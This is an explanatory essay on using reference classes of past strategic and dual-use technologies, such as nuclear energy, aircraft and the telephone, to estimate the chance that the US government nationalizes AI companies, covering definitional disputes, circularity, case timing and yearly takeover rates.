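# Building a reference class of strategic technologies to forecast the nationalization of AI

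## What can a reference class tell us about AI nationalization?

Nationalization is the transfer of privately held assets or firms to state ownership. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and forecasters have begun to ask how long the government will leave this work to them. A forecaster can list earlier technologies that mattered greatly to states, such as nuclear energy, aircraft and the telephone, count how many came under state control, and use that share as a first estimate of the chance that AI will too.

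AI nationalization became a mainstream political question in 2026. In June, Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026) reported that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich owners should not hold. Adam Thierer disagreed in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If Thierer is right, these calls are weak evidence of what will happen, because they accompany both the technologies that governments took over and those they left alone. Counting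 outcomes might distinguish the two groups.

Planners have practical reasons to want a probability for a government AI project. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), which reports on a forecasting workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that policy researchers who draft safety rules for such a project are already assuming that it is reasonably likely. Predictions varied widely at the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner had forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, while the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% chance to a government project developing "transformative AI". An overconfident claim that Washington is about to start a project might also lead other countries to start their own.

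Whether AI is nationalized also affects what work is needed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list different research questions for each of four scenarios, one of which is a US national project. They ask how the government could bring other developers into a national project, and how to stop companies racing one another under light regulation. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes a trade-off between risks. If a few governments held the technology, fewer dangerous systems would spread, but a malign leader who captured one of those governments might be very hard to remove.

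### The outside view and the inside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the people involved, their plans, and the obstacles ahead. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how often similar things have happened before. The reference class is the set of past cases that resemble the event in ways thought to affect the outcome, and the base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. In *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, the mathematician James Franklin gives the example of a passenger who knows that nearly all flights land safely and so can expect the next one to land safely too.

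The two views can lead the same person to very different answers. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member estimated how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team continued anyway and finished after eight years.

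Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh put its base cost at £255 million and added about 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of roughly £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup reviewed the figure using the record of earlier rail projects. They calculated that an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding 57% to the base cost, for a total of £400 million. Nationalization is a yes-or-no outcome, so the distribution reduces to a single number, the base rate.

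It is less clear how well this success carries over to nationalization. Planners underestimate costs because they are optimistic about their own projects or want the funding, and past results correct for that. Someone forecasting what a government will do to other people's companies has no such obvious bias. But *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) also describes a broader habit, in which people treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. This habit may affect forecasts of nationalization too, since much writing about governments and AI takes the form of scenarios.

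Flyvbjerg concedes that past cases can't be used to predict an outcome without precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find when the technology is new. The method works best for projects that are new to their planners but common elsewhere, which describes a tram line much better than advanced AI.

### One event, many classes

Any event belongs to many classes, and the base rate can change with the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* gives average cost overruns for 25 types of project, including 120% for nuclear power, 60% for aerospace, 34% for rail and 1% for solar power. Because there is no fleet of past fusion power plants, planners of new ones assemble mixed classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport infrastructure, according to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing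 standard* (2026). A fusion plant with a budget of $1 billion would cost $2.2 billion if it overran like the average nuclear plant, $1.6 billion like the average aerospace project, and $1.34 billion like the average rail project. All three comparisons are defensible, and we can't tell from the cost records alone which is right.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem extends beyond frequentism, the account most philosophers associate it with, which identifies a probability with how often an outcome occurs in a class. He says it also affects versions of the main rival accounts, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster gains little by calling the number a personal estimate, because the estimate still depends on how the forecaster classifies the event.

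Advanced AI fits several reference classes about equally well. It is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves for a long time, spreads across the economy and has many uses. It has civilian and military applications. It is also a very expensive engineering project and the latest in a long series of AI systems. In the historical data that Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants, the share of government-led cases ranged from 23% to 78% across classes of this kind.

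A spread that wide lets people pick the reference class that supports their case. The legal scholar Edward Cheng (2009) studied this problem in court cases, where each side can propose the class that suits it and statistics become easy to manipulate. Forecasters call this "reference-class tennis", in which two people keep proposing rival classes and end up back at their original intuitions.

### Which features matter, and how would anyone know?

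Franklin gives the most usable answer so far in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), a reply to Edward Cheng. Franklin proposes that a feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, and that the right reference class is the set of past cases that share every relevant feature with the case at hand.

Franklin gives the example of a New York court sentencing Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian heroin smuggler. The court had to estimate how much heroin he had carried through Kennedy Airport on seven undetected trips, so it used the average amount that officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll collectors, as he had a day job on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody has reason to think that collecting tolls affects how much heroin a smuggler carries.

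In Franklin's account, researchers can learn which features are relevant by measuring correlations in data or by drawing on prior knowledge, which others should scrutinize like any other evidence. For nationalization, there are too few cases to measure many correlations. Suppose five yes-or-no features might matter: whether the technology has military uses, whether it spreads through the whole economy, whether it costs a noticeable share of national income, whether a rival power is pursuing it, and whether private investors already fund it. These features produce 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Anderson-Samways and Delaney had 35 past American innovations, or about one per combination, and there may well be none with the same combination as AI.

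Testing more features would not help much, because a researcher who tests 20 irrelevant ones at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look relevant by chance. A regression can estimate the probability of nationalization for combinations of features that no past case has, but a simple one assumes that each feature shifts the probability by the same amount regardless of the others. That could easily be false. For example, high cost might lead the state to get involved only where private investors cannot pay, and a few dozen cases are too few to show this.

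In practice, then, choosing the relevant features depends mostly on prior knowledge. Anderson-Samways and Delaney adopt Franklin's criterion but count a feature as relevant if it is "hypothetically correlated" with the outcome. They reason that general-purpose technologies promise large profits, which should draw in private firms, and that very costly projects favour governments, which have more money than any single company. They think dual-use technologies could end up under either private or state control. These arguments are sensible, but they are inside-view arguments, and they shape the result before anyone has counted a case. A base rate for state control therefore depends on a theory of why states take control of technologies, and readers need to know that theory to judge the number.

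When the ideal class is too small, the forecaster must use wider classes that share only some of the relevant features, and these may give conflicting estimates. Franklin borrows an invented example in which 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Without data on Texan philosophers, there is no accepted rule for combining the two figures to estimate the probability that Jones is a millionaire, and Franklin calls the problem unsolved. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show that statistical methods applied to large datasets can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual prediction, such as whether AI will be nationalized.

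The exercise still has some use. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) replies to the tennis objection that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of their rates helps indicate a reasonable range, and that anyone can see which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The range can be very wide. In that paper, the classes gave probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 that AGI causes human extinction by 2070. But even with a wide range, someone who is nearly certain has to explain why AI should behave unlike most of its predecessors.

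### Building, taking over and controlling

Forecasters often combine questions that need separate answers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), for instance, contrasts today's private AI development with the state's role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The American government built nuclear weapons through its own project, while regulated private companies, chiefly AT&T, ran most of the country's telephone network for most of the twentieth century. The state cared about both technologies, but the two cases suggest different futures for an AI company.

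Workshop participants estimated how likely the US government is to build advanced AI itself. A project counted only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. This could happen through a government laboratory, a government-directed consortium, a private contractor, legal compulsion of a company, or nationalization of a company's project partway through. Assuming that the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the United States by 2035, participants gave an average probability of 34% to a government-led project building it, but only 4% to this happening through nationalization. Quoting the 34% as the chance of nationalization would overstate the workshop's figure more than eightfold. The 4% also excludes a takeover after the system is built.

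Whether a state will take over the firms building AI is a question about ownership, which partial stakes complicate. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the Trump administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel before the president raised the idea of stakes in AI companies. A minority holding gives the public a share of the profits, but it need not give the government the power to decide what a company builds or releases.

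A state can also control firms without owning them, through contracts, licensing and legal orders. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) describes the gradual growth of such control. They think it is more likely than a new Manhattan Project, partly because frontier AI already involves more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people. The Cairo Review essay likewise treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum, and focuses on who holds the models and who decides on their release. Under the workshop's definition, a project would still have counted as private if the president could halt any training run but never did, and the company went on to deploy its model.

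The chance of a takeover may also depend on how much control a state already has. The Cairo Review essay argues that China has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through procurement, registration rules, computing resources and party channels. If that is right, growing control without ownership could make nationalization less likely for a time, and forecasters who treat every new rule as a step towards nationalization will overestimate how likely it is.

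Each question also needs its own list of past cases. The atomic bomb is a case of a state building a strategic technology, but it doesn't belong on a list for estimating how often governments take over private firms, because no American company owned a bomb that the government could have taken. That list should contain industries where private firms already operated, including the many that no government tried to acquire. Almost every important industry is regulated, so almost any would count to some degree as a case of control without ownership. The base rate for that question therefore depends heavily on how much control the forecaster requires to count a case as a yes.

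## Which technologies count as strategic or dual-use?

Forecasters looking for precedents for AI often start from technologies that were "strategic" or "dual-use", but neither term has a settled meaning. In 1985 the political scientist David Baldwin wrote that people had been arguing for thirty years about what makes goods strategic. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) found that the question was still no clearer and that many scholars and policymakers relied on gut feeling. The definition a forecaster chooses can determine whether even a case as prominent as nuclear energy counts.

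### Importance, spillovers and rivalry

Ding and Dafoe call a good or technology strategic if a nation needs the highest levels of its government to attend to it in order to hold its own against other nations. They put the idea in a rough formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, who therefore give it too little weight. A company that funds basic research bears the full cost but captures only part of the benefit, so it tends to invest too little. Branches of the armed forces can also invest too little, because each puts its own needs first.

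The third factor, "nationalization", is the degree to which the externality is rivalrous between nations, so that one country gains or loses while its rivals do not. Basic medical research scores low because its benefits soon reach everyone. The name is misleading because the factor has nothing to do with state ownership, and even a wholly private industry can score high. To avoid confusion, the factor is called "rivalry" in the rest of this section.

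Because the formula multiplies the factors, high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third. An asset that scored 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and 0.1 for rivalry would have a strategic level of about 0.08, below the 0.125 of an asset that scored 0.5 on all three. Ding and Dafoe accept that there are grey zones and set no cutoff, so anyone who uses the formula to build a reference class must choose one.

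"The Logic of Strategic Assets" describes three kinds of externality, which it calls strategic logics. The cumulative logic applies to industries that newcomers find very hard to enter, because scale, experience or an early start gives existing producers a lasting advantage. The paper's main example is aircraft engines from 1945 to the present. Chinese defence firms still lag behind the leading producers despite government support, because development is expensive and learning is slow. Stealth fighters are another example, because much of the knowledge needed to build them lies in how organizations work, so a rival can't acquire it by stealing blueprints.

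The infrastructure logic applies to technologies that raise the performance of a whole economy or military. Examples include railroads (1850 to 1890), electricity (1890 to 1920) and, for the military, radar (1930 to 1945). American railroads let workers move, helped factories grow and opened distant markets for food, but investors could capture only part of these gains. The German navy started work on radar in the early 1930s but did not share it with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters took off to intercept it.

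Under the dependency logic, an asset is strategic because it has few substitutes and an adversary could cut off the supply. Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply before the First World War. The British naval blockade stopped Germany's imports. Individual buyers had little reason to prepare for such a loss, although the whole country would suffer from it.

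An asset can fit several strategic logics at once, as advanced chips do. Only a few companies can afford to make them, better chips improve products across the electronics industry, and both weapons and civilian industries depend on a small group of foundries.

Some very important things are not strategic by this test. Infantry units need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they require no special attention from national leaders. Wheat fails for a similar reason. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, has enormous barriers to entry, but its members will share what they learn, so it scores low on rivalry. Even nuclear weapons may fail, because there is no externality to correct if a state already controls them and takes full account of their effects.

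A technology can become strategic and later stop being so. Steel lost this status once its production methods became standardized and spread easily between countries. In the trade disputes of the 1980s and 1990s, American officials protected supercomputers more actively than steel, although the market for supercomputers was much smaller. Anyone who includes steel in a reference class therefore has to specify which decades they mean.

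Ding and Dafoe offer a theory of when governments should pay attention to an asset, and they warn against adopting an industrial policy for it just because it has been called strategic. Governments can respond to an externality with subsidies, stockpiles, export controls or trade agreements, none of which changes ownership. A high strategic level therefore gives a government a reason to act, but it is much weaker evidence that the government will take over the companies involved.

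### Military significance and general-purpose technologies

An older and simpler test counts any asset that is useful in war as strategic. The economist Thomas Schelling described this view in 1958, and it shaped the lists of 20 critical technologies that the US Department of Defense published each year from 1989 to 1992. The test is easy to apply, but it includes machine guns along with stealth fighters. It can also miss the obscure suppliers on which weapons depend. In November 1988 the American company Avtex, the only producer of the rayon fibres used in missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Existing supplies would have run out before a replacement could be certified, so government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open.

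To find precedents for AI, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) defines a "strategic general-purpose technology" as one that spreads across many parts of the economy, could create vast economic value and could substantially affect national security. It may affect security by being useful to armed forces, or by exposing the public or the state to harm through misuse, accidents or competitive pressure.

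Leung rated seven candidate technologies on economic value, security and general purpose. Biotechnology and cryptography scored high on all three, and aerospace scored moderate on general purpose and high on the other two. Leung used these three technologies as case studies. Nuclear technology scored high on economic value and security but low on general purpose. Microprocessors scored high on economic value and general purpose but low on security. Lasers scored moderate or low on all three properties, and nanotechnology was too uncertain to rate on two of them.

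The rating for microprocessors is surprising because Ding and Dafoe use chips as a leading example of a strategic asset. Dafoe also helped Leung refine the concept and later examined the thesis. If researchers this closely connected can classify chips differently, forecasters who have never met will probably disagree about many more cases.

The two tests also treat private profit differently. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology is strategic partly because its developers cannot capture all the gains. Leung requires that developers can capture substantial gains directly, and excludes technologies such as transport infrastructure that private companies would have little incentive to develop without state help. This requirement makes sense for a study of how states and companies interact, since both need a reason to take part. But it excludes some cases in which a government had to lead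 because nobody else would, so the requirement itself probably lowers the share of government-led projects.

### Two meanings of dual-use

EU export controls define dual-use items as goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of EU Regulation 2021/821. The definition includes anything someone could use to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*.

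That definition would cover many ordinary products, including the personal smartphones that soldiers use at work. Officials narrow it with a list of controlled items and technical thresholds. According to the European Parliament, the list's categories include nuclear materials, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, navigation, and aerospace. The list implements several international agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which participating states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Ding and Dafoe explain that American export controls also rest on an idea of strategic assets tied to military uses and users.

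In research ethics, "dual-use" usually means having both beneficial and harmful uses. Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith (2014), in *Governing 'dual-use' research in Canada*, define it this way and treat the contrast between civilian and military uses as one case. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition so that it can discuss more than military activity involving robots. *Defusing the legal and ethical minefield of epigenetic applications in the military* quotes a narrower definition that the US National Academies use for the life sciences. It covers research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a large scale.

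The two meanings lead to different lists of cases. A method for spraying bacteria to control gypsy moths could help someone spread anthrax, so an ethicist would call it dual-use even if no army wanted it. The forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* used the beneficial-and-harmful meaning, and the non-American cases its organizers removed included mousepox and bird flu experiments. A forecaster thinking of export controls could easily mistake the resulting rate for one about military technology.

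Some definitions also specify which use came first. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) quote the US National Research Council, which in 2004 described dual-use technologies as those intended for civilian use that can also serve military purposes. Read literally, this excludes GPS, which the American military built and later opened to civilians. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens call this difference "directionality", and speculate that the public may accept military technology that benefits civilians more readily than civilian technology put to military use.

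The direction in which a technology moves between commercial and military uses may matter even more for nationalization, because a government cannot take over a technology that it has owned from the start, such as the atomic bomb. Ding and Dafoe observe that the flow from commercial to military uses has become more important than the reverse. Older dual-use cases may therefore overstate how often governments lead development now.

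### Official lists of critical technologies

A forecaster could avoid these arguments by using a government's own list, but past lists have used inconsistent criteria or given none. In the 1980s and 1990s, American officials, academics and industry groups worried about competition from Japan and published dozens of major lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of six reports from 1987 to 1991, which found that the reports differed in their criteria, time horizons and methods. The National Critical Technologies Panel, which the government set up in 1990 to settle the question, gave no criteria and left the choice to 13 people from government and industry.

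Small decisions about categories changed the conclusions. For 1985 to 1988, the United States had a trade deficit of $17 billion when analysts counted by high-tech industry, but a surplus of $3.5 billion when they counted by high-tech product. The industry figures included goods such as scales and cash registers, because these belonged to the same official category as computers.

The current American lists come from the White House. The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024) describes how one of the council's subcommittees worked with the National Security Council to choose priorities and update them at least every two years. The latest version, published in August 2026 as an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), defines critical and emerging technologies as advanced technologies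 that are, or may become, critically important to national security. It calls this a narrower group than all technologies important to national security.

The revision cut the number of categories from 18 to 14, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. Gas turbine engines had their own category in 2024 but not in 2026, although Ding and Dafoe regard aircraft engines as strategic throughout the period since 1945. Even within the new strategy, which technologies count depends on the purpose. The full list has 14 technologies, but the White House names only 12 of them as supporting advantage on the battlefield, leaving out biotechnology and quantum information technologies.

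### Ten technologies under four tests

The table below applies four of the tests to ten American technologies, including recombinant DNA (techniques for joining genetic material from different sources) and public-key cryptography (which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key). The ten are illustrations rather than a sample, so the share that passes a test is not a meaningful statistic.

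| Technology | Strategic formula | Strategic general-purpose technology | EU dual-use list | US list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Unclear: hard to enter, but the state may already account for the externalities | Out: too few uses | In | In |
| Satellite communications | In: hard to enter | In, as aerospace | In | In |
| Synthetic rubber | In during the Second World War | Out: too few uses | Out, except perhaps as a special material | Out |
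| Telephony | In: benefits spread through the national economy | Unclear: wide use, but debatable security relevance | In | Out, except future wireless networks |
| Aircraft | In | In, as aerospace | In | Out, except hypersonic and autonomous aircraft |
| Semiconductors | In | Out: low security rating | In | In |
| Electronic computing | In | In | In | In |
| Recombinant DNA | In | In, as biotechnology | Partly: items usable for biological weapons | In |
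| GPS | Unclear: rivals can use the open signal | Unclear: part of aerospace, but the signal is free | In | In |
| Public-key cryptography | Out: published methods reach rivals | In | In | In, as post-quantum cryptography |

Ding and Dafoe class aircraft engines, integrated circuits and recombinant DNA as strategic, and they mention computers and telecommunications as examples of particular logics. The other entries in the first column are judgements that extend their formula to new cases. For instance, academics published the idea of public-key cryptography openly in the 1970s, so it resembles the basic science publications that Ding and Dafoe say fail on rivalry. Someone who focused on the skill needed to build secure products could reasonably disagree. Leung did not rate synthetic rubber, telephony or computing in general. For the EU list, "in" means that a category covers the technology,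 though many everyday products in that category need no licence.

Only satellite communications and electronic computing clearly pass all four tests. Synthetic rubber passes one, and only for a few years. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber in 1942, much as the British blockade cut Germany off from nitrates. A forecaster who relied on the 2026 list would miss synthetic rubber, even though it shows how a government behaves when it loses an essential supply.

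Nuclear energy passes both official tests, fails Leung's and may fail the strategic formula. Nuclear technology is also the case people cite most often when they argue that governments take charge of powerful technologies. Excluding it has a large effect because the class is small. Five of the ten technologies clearly pass Leung's test, so changing the outcome of one would move the base rate by 20 percentage points. Eight are clearly on the EU list, so changing the outcome of one would move the rate by 12.5 points.

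The American list is the least suited to historical work because it is forward-looking. It includes "future generation" wireless networks and "next-generation" computing but leaves out mature technologies, however much they once mattered. A list written in 1945 would surely have included aircraft. A historian would need the list that officials had at the time of each case, but for most of the twentieth century no such list exists in a comparable form.

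AI passes three of the four tests. Ding and Dafoe find all three logics in AI and consider the infrastructure logic the most important, Leung treats AI as an emerging strategic general-purpose technology, and the White House lists AI and autonomy as one of its 14 areas. The EU list has no category for AI, though its categories for electronics and computers cover the kinds of hardware AI runs on. A forecaster who wants cases like AI has some reason to prefer a test that AI clearly passes, but the three tests it passes classify nuclear energy, semiconductors and aircraft differently.

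### When the state's interest is part of the test

Every one of these tests risks circular reasoning. If a technology counts as strategic because the state took an interest in it, the definition partly explains a high rate of state involvement among strategic technologies. The clearest example is the definition of critical and emerging technologies behind earlier American lists. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024), it covered technologies that the National Security Council had identified and assessed as critical, or potentially critical, to national security, so no technology could qualify until officials had identified it.

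Leung writes that security relevance "guarantees the involvement of the state". If so, a forecaster who counts any state involvement as a yes will get a rate of 100% for strategic general-purpose technologies and learn nothing from the count. But Leung's definition leaves open whether the state will buy from companies, regulate them or take them over, so the share of these technologies that is nationalized could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

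Likewise, a technology's place on an official list shows that officials care about it, but gives little sign that they intend to own it. The White House wants agencies to form partnerships with private companies in the early and middle stages of development, and in most cases to rely even more on the private sector in later stages, including as a customer.

Circularity can still distort an estimate of how often governments take over strategic technologies. Suppose there have been 40 technologies of equal economic and military importance, and the government took over 8 of them, or 20%. Historians later describe all 8 as strategic, because the takeovers made their importance obvious, but give that label to only 8 of the 32 that stayed private. A forecaster who looks up "strategic technologies" will find 16 cases, half of which ended in a takeover. The forecaster's rate is 50% instead of 20%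 only because the takeovers affected which technologies were labeled strategic.

Ding and Dafoe's formula avoids much of this problem by separating the attention a technology needs from the attention it gets. In 1986 the American government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Most of the industry was not strategic under the formula, because many of the tools were standard models that several countries could supply. The rayon fibres made by Avtex were strategic under the formula, although military planners had overlooked them. Because the formula can classify a technology as strategic whether or not officials treated it that way, a researcher can at least ask how often strategic technologies drew a government response.

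But the formula can produce the opposite error if the researcher applies it after a takeover. Nuclear weapons, for example, may score low because the state already accounts for their effects, so a successful takeover can remove a technology from the class. In the example above, suppose that 4 of the 8 takeovers drop out for this reason while all 32 private cases remain. The rate falls to 4 in 36, or about 11%. To avoid this, the researcher has to score each technology as it stood before the government acted.

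Timing also determines whether selecting cases by state interest is legitimate. The American government is already interested in AI, so a forecaster may reasonably ask how often governments went on to take over technologies that had attracted similar interest. That class would rightly leave out technologies that officials ignored, because AI is not one of them. But the forecaster must not treat the takeover itself, or anything that followed from it, as proof that the government was interested.

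In most historical cases, it is hard to judge whether a technology was strategic without being influenced by what later happened to it. Two kinds of evidence help. One is a dated record of official interest from before the decision about ownership, such as a budget request, a hearing or an entry on a list. The other is information that does not depend on the government's opinion, such as the number of suppliers, the range of industries using the technology, or how long a replacement would take to develop. A researcher can give this information to raters without naming the technology or saying what happened to it, though most raters would still recognize the atomic bomb.

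## What should one case be, and at what moment should it be judged?

After deciding which technologies are strategic, a researcher still has to decide what counts as one case. Aircraft could be a single case, defined either as the airplane the Wright brothers flew in 1903 or as the technology that companies and armed forces developed over the following decades. Each aircraft firm or each national aircraft industry could also be a separate case. Or the researcher could count the years in which private aircraft industries were exposed to a takeover, and calculate how often one happened.

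What counts as one case, and when it is judged, can change whether it is recorded as nationalized. France began nationalizing its military aircraft makers in 1936, while the American industry stayed private. But in June 1941 the US Army seized a North American Aviation plant during a strike and returned it within weeks. That seizure could count as state control if each case is an American firm, but not if each case is an American technology, since aircraft manufacturing as a whole remained private.

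Inventions are easy to list but have no natural size. An analysis that estimated the rate of US government control over important innovations at 28% counted nanotechnology as one case and a method for extending a virus's host range as another. If the state led 3 of 10 technologies, the rate is 30%. Splitting one of those 3 into three separate inventions raises the rate to 5 of 12, or 42%, although the history is the same.

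### The airplane and the human genome

The 28% estimate also led to a dispute about timing. It is based on 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023, and almost all the judgements about control come from earlier research by Bill Anderson-Samways, who co-wrote the report on the forecasting workshop. Control meant, roughly, that the government could make at least half of the important decisions just before the first successful development and deployment. The airplane counts as private under this rule because the Wright brothers did not work for the government.

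A critic objected that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the American government during the Second World War, and that the decoding of the human genome was counted as private although the government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The airplane objection is about timing, since government control in 1903 can differ from government control in 1943. The genome objection is about who was in charge at the moment of success, so choosing a better date would not settle it. If both cases were reclassified as government-controlled, the rate would rise from 28% to 35%.

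The author replied that the labels were imperfect but probably a reasonable approximation on average, and cited the Wright brothers to explain the airplane's label. The critic answered that by the same rule AI could never count as government-controlled, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks with little government involvement. That example is debatable, since the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work in the 1950s. But the critic is right that we can infer very little about who will control advanced AI now from who invented neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s.

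In response, the author argued that nobody knows which step towards AGI will be crucial. It could be a scientific breakthrough, a massive increase in scale, or a new combination of existing technologies, so past cases judged at a mixture of stages might be a reasonable guide. This defence holds only if the mixture roughly matches the chances of each path for AI, and if the researcher chose each stage without regard to the outcome. The author admitted choosing stages inconsistently and said that, with more time, it would be better to score government control at every stage and weight the stages by their likely importance for AGI.

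That method would make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose the airplane scores 0 for government control at its invention and 0.8 in wartime production. If invention gets 30% of the weight and production 70%, the airplane's overall score is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the weights are swapped, the score is 0.24. The critic and the author could then argue about the weights, which concern the future of AI, rather than about whether the airplane was "really" private.

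### Coding each phase separately

Leung's study of strategic general-purpose technologies already divides their development into stages. In "emergence and promise", scientists lay the foundations, mostly with government money, because the prospects are too uncertain for private investors. "Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when the first companies appear, researchers file more patents and private investors put in money. In "consolidation and contestation", a few companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the state intensify.

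Leung dates the phases for three American technologies as follows.

| Technology | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | From 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | From 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | From 1991 |

A researcher could record who funded, owned and restricted each technology in each phase, which would give nine entries instead of three. The entries for one technology may well differ, because Leung expects the kind of influence the state has to change as a technology matures. Companies replace the state as the main source of research money and technical skill. The state becomes more able and willing to pass laws aimed at particular products and companies, and tries harder to keep the technology from reaching adversaries. A researcher who judges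 every technology in its first phase will therefore see the state paying for research but miss most of the later restrictions on companies.

Separate phases also allow a fairer comparison with AI. In 2019, Leung dated AI's first phase from 1956 to 2012 and its second from 2013. The inventors of neural networks belong to the first phase, so they should be compared with the early scientists in other fields. The companies that a government might take over today belong to a later phase, so they should be compared with aerospace after 1992, biotechnology after 1980 and cryptography after 1981.

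The scheme has three problems. Leung's aerospace case begins in 1957 and mostly concerns space technology, so someone coding the airplane would have to choose new dates. Leung also adjusted the model while studying these three histories, so its good fit with them is weaker evidence for it. The third phase raises the circularity problem again, because it is defined partly by growing conflict with the state and typically begins with an accident or misuse that prompts regulation. A researcher would therefore find that states nearly always restrict companies in that phase. The definition does not mention ownership, though, so counting takeovers could still be informative.

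### Who built it, and who took it over?

Later events can't change who first built a technology, so each technology can be counted once to find the share that governments built first. But a government can take over a private industry in any year in which private companies own the technology, so takeovers should be measured as a rate per year of private ownership.

How the telephone is classified depends on whether a case is an invention or a takeover. Alexander Graham Bell developed it with private backers in the 1870s, so it counts as a private invention. In August 1918, during the First World War, the US government took control of the country's telephone companies and returned them a year later. A dataset of takeovers should include this event, which a dataset of inventors would leave out.

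According to Leung, NASA inherited 8,000 employees, three major laboratories and an annual budget of $100 million from the agency it replaced in 1958. It soon absorbed a Naval Research Laboratory group, the Army Ballistic Missile Agency and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology managed. The state's role in space technology was enormous, but none of these organizations was a private company, so NASA's growth adds nothing to a count of nationalized firms.

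The 28% estimate is about who built each technology. Most of the technologies that a government could later have taken over are among the other 72%, and the estimate doesn't cover what happened to them afterwards. A forecaster therefore can't get a chance of nationalization by adjusting the 28% up or down. Estimating that chance requires a new count, with a different starting date for each case.

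### Rates per year at risk

The new count needs two numbers, which are the takeovers and the years in which one could have happened. A technology that spends 40 years in private hands contributes 40 "technology-years", whether or not the government ever takes it over. Dividing takeovers by technology-years gives a yearly rate, written λ (lambda). If the rate stays constant, the probability of at least one takeover in the next T years is

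P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where exp(−λT) is the probability that no takeover happens in that time.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 technologies each spent 40 years in private hands and that governments took over 2 of them at the end. That is 2 takeovers in 400 technology-years, so λ = 2/400 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year. Over ten years, λT = 0.05 and P = 1 − exp(−0.05) ≈ 0.049, or about 5%. Multiplying the yearly chances of staying private gives nearly the same answer, because a technology with a 99.5% chance of staying private each year has a 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95% chance of staying private for ten years.

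The same data also show that governments took over 2 of the 10 technologies, or 20%. Both figures are correct, but the 20% covers 40 years. A forecaster who used it as the chance of a takeover in the next decade would overstate the risk fourfold. Many arguments about AI concern periods of ten years or less, so this mistake could matter more than the choice between two definitions of "strategic".

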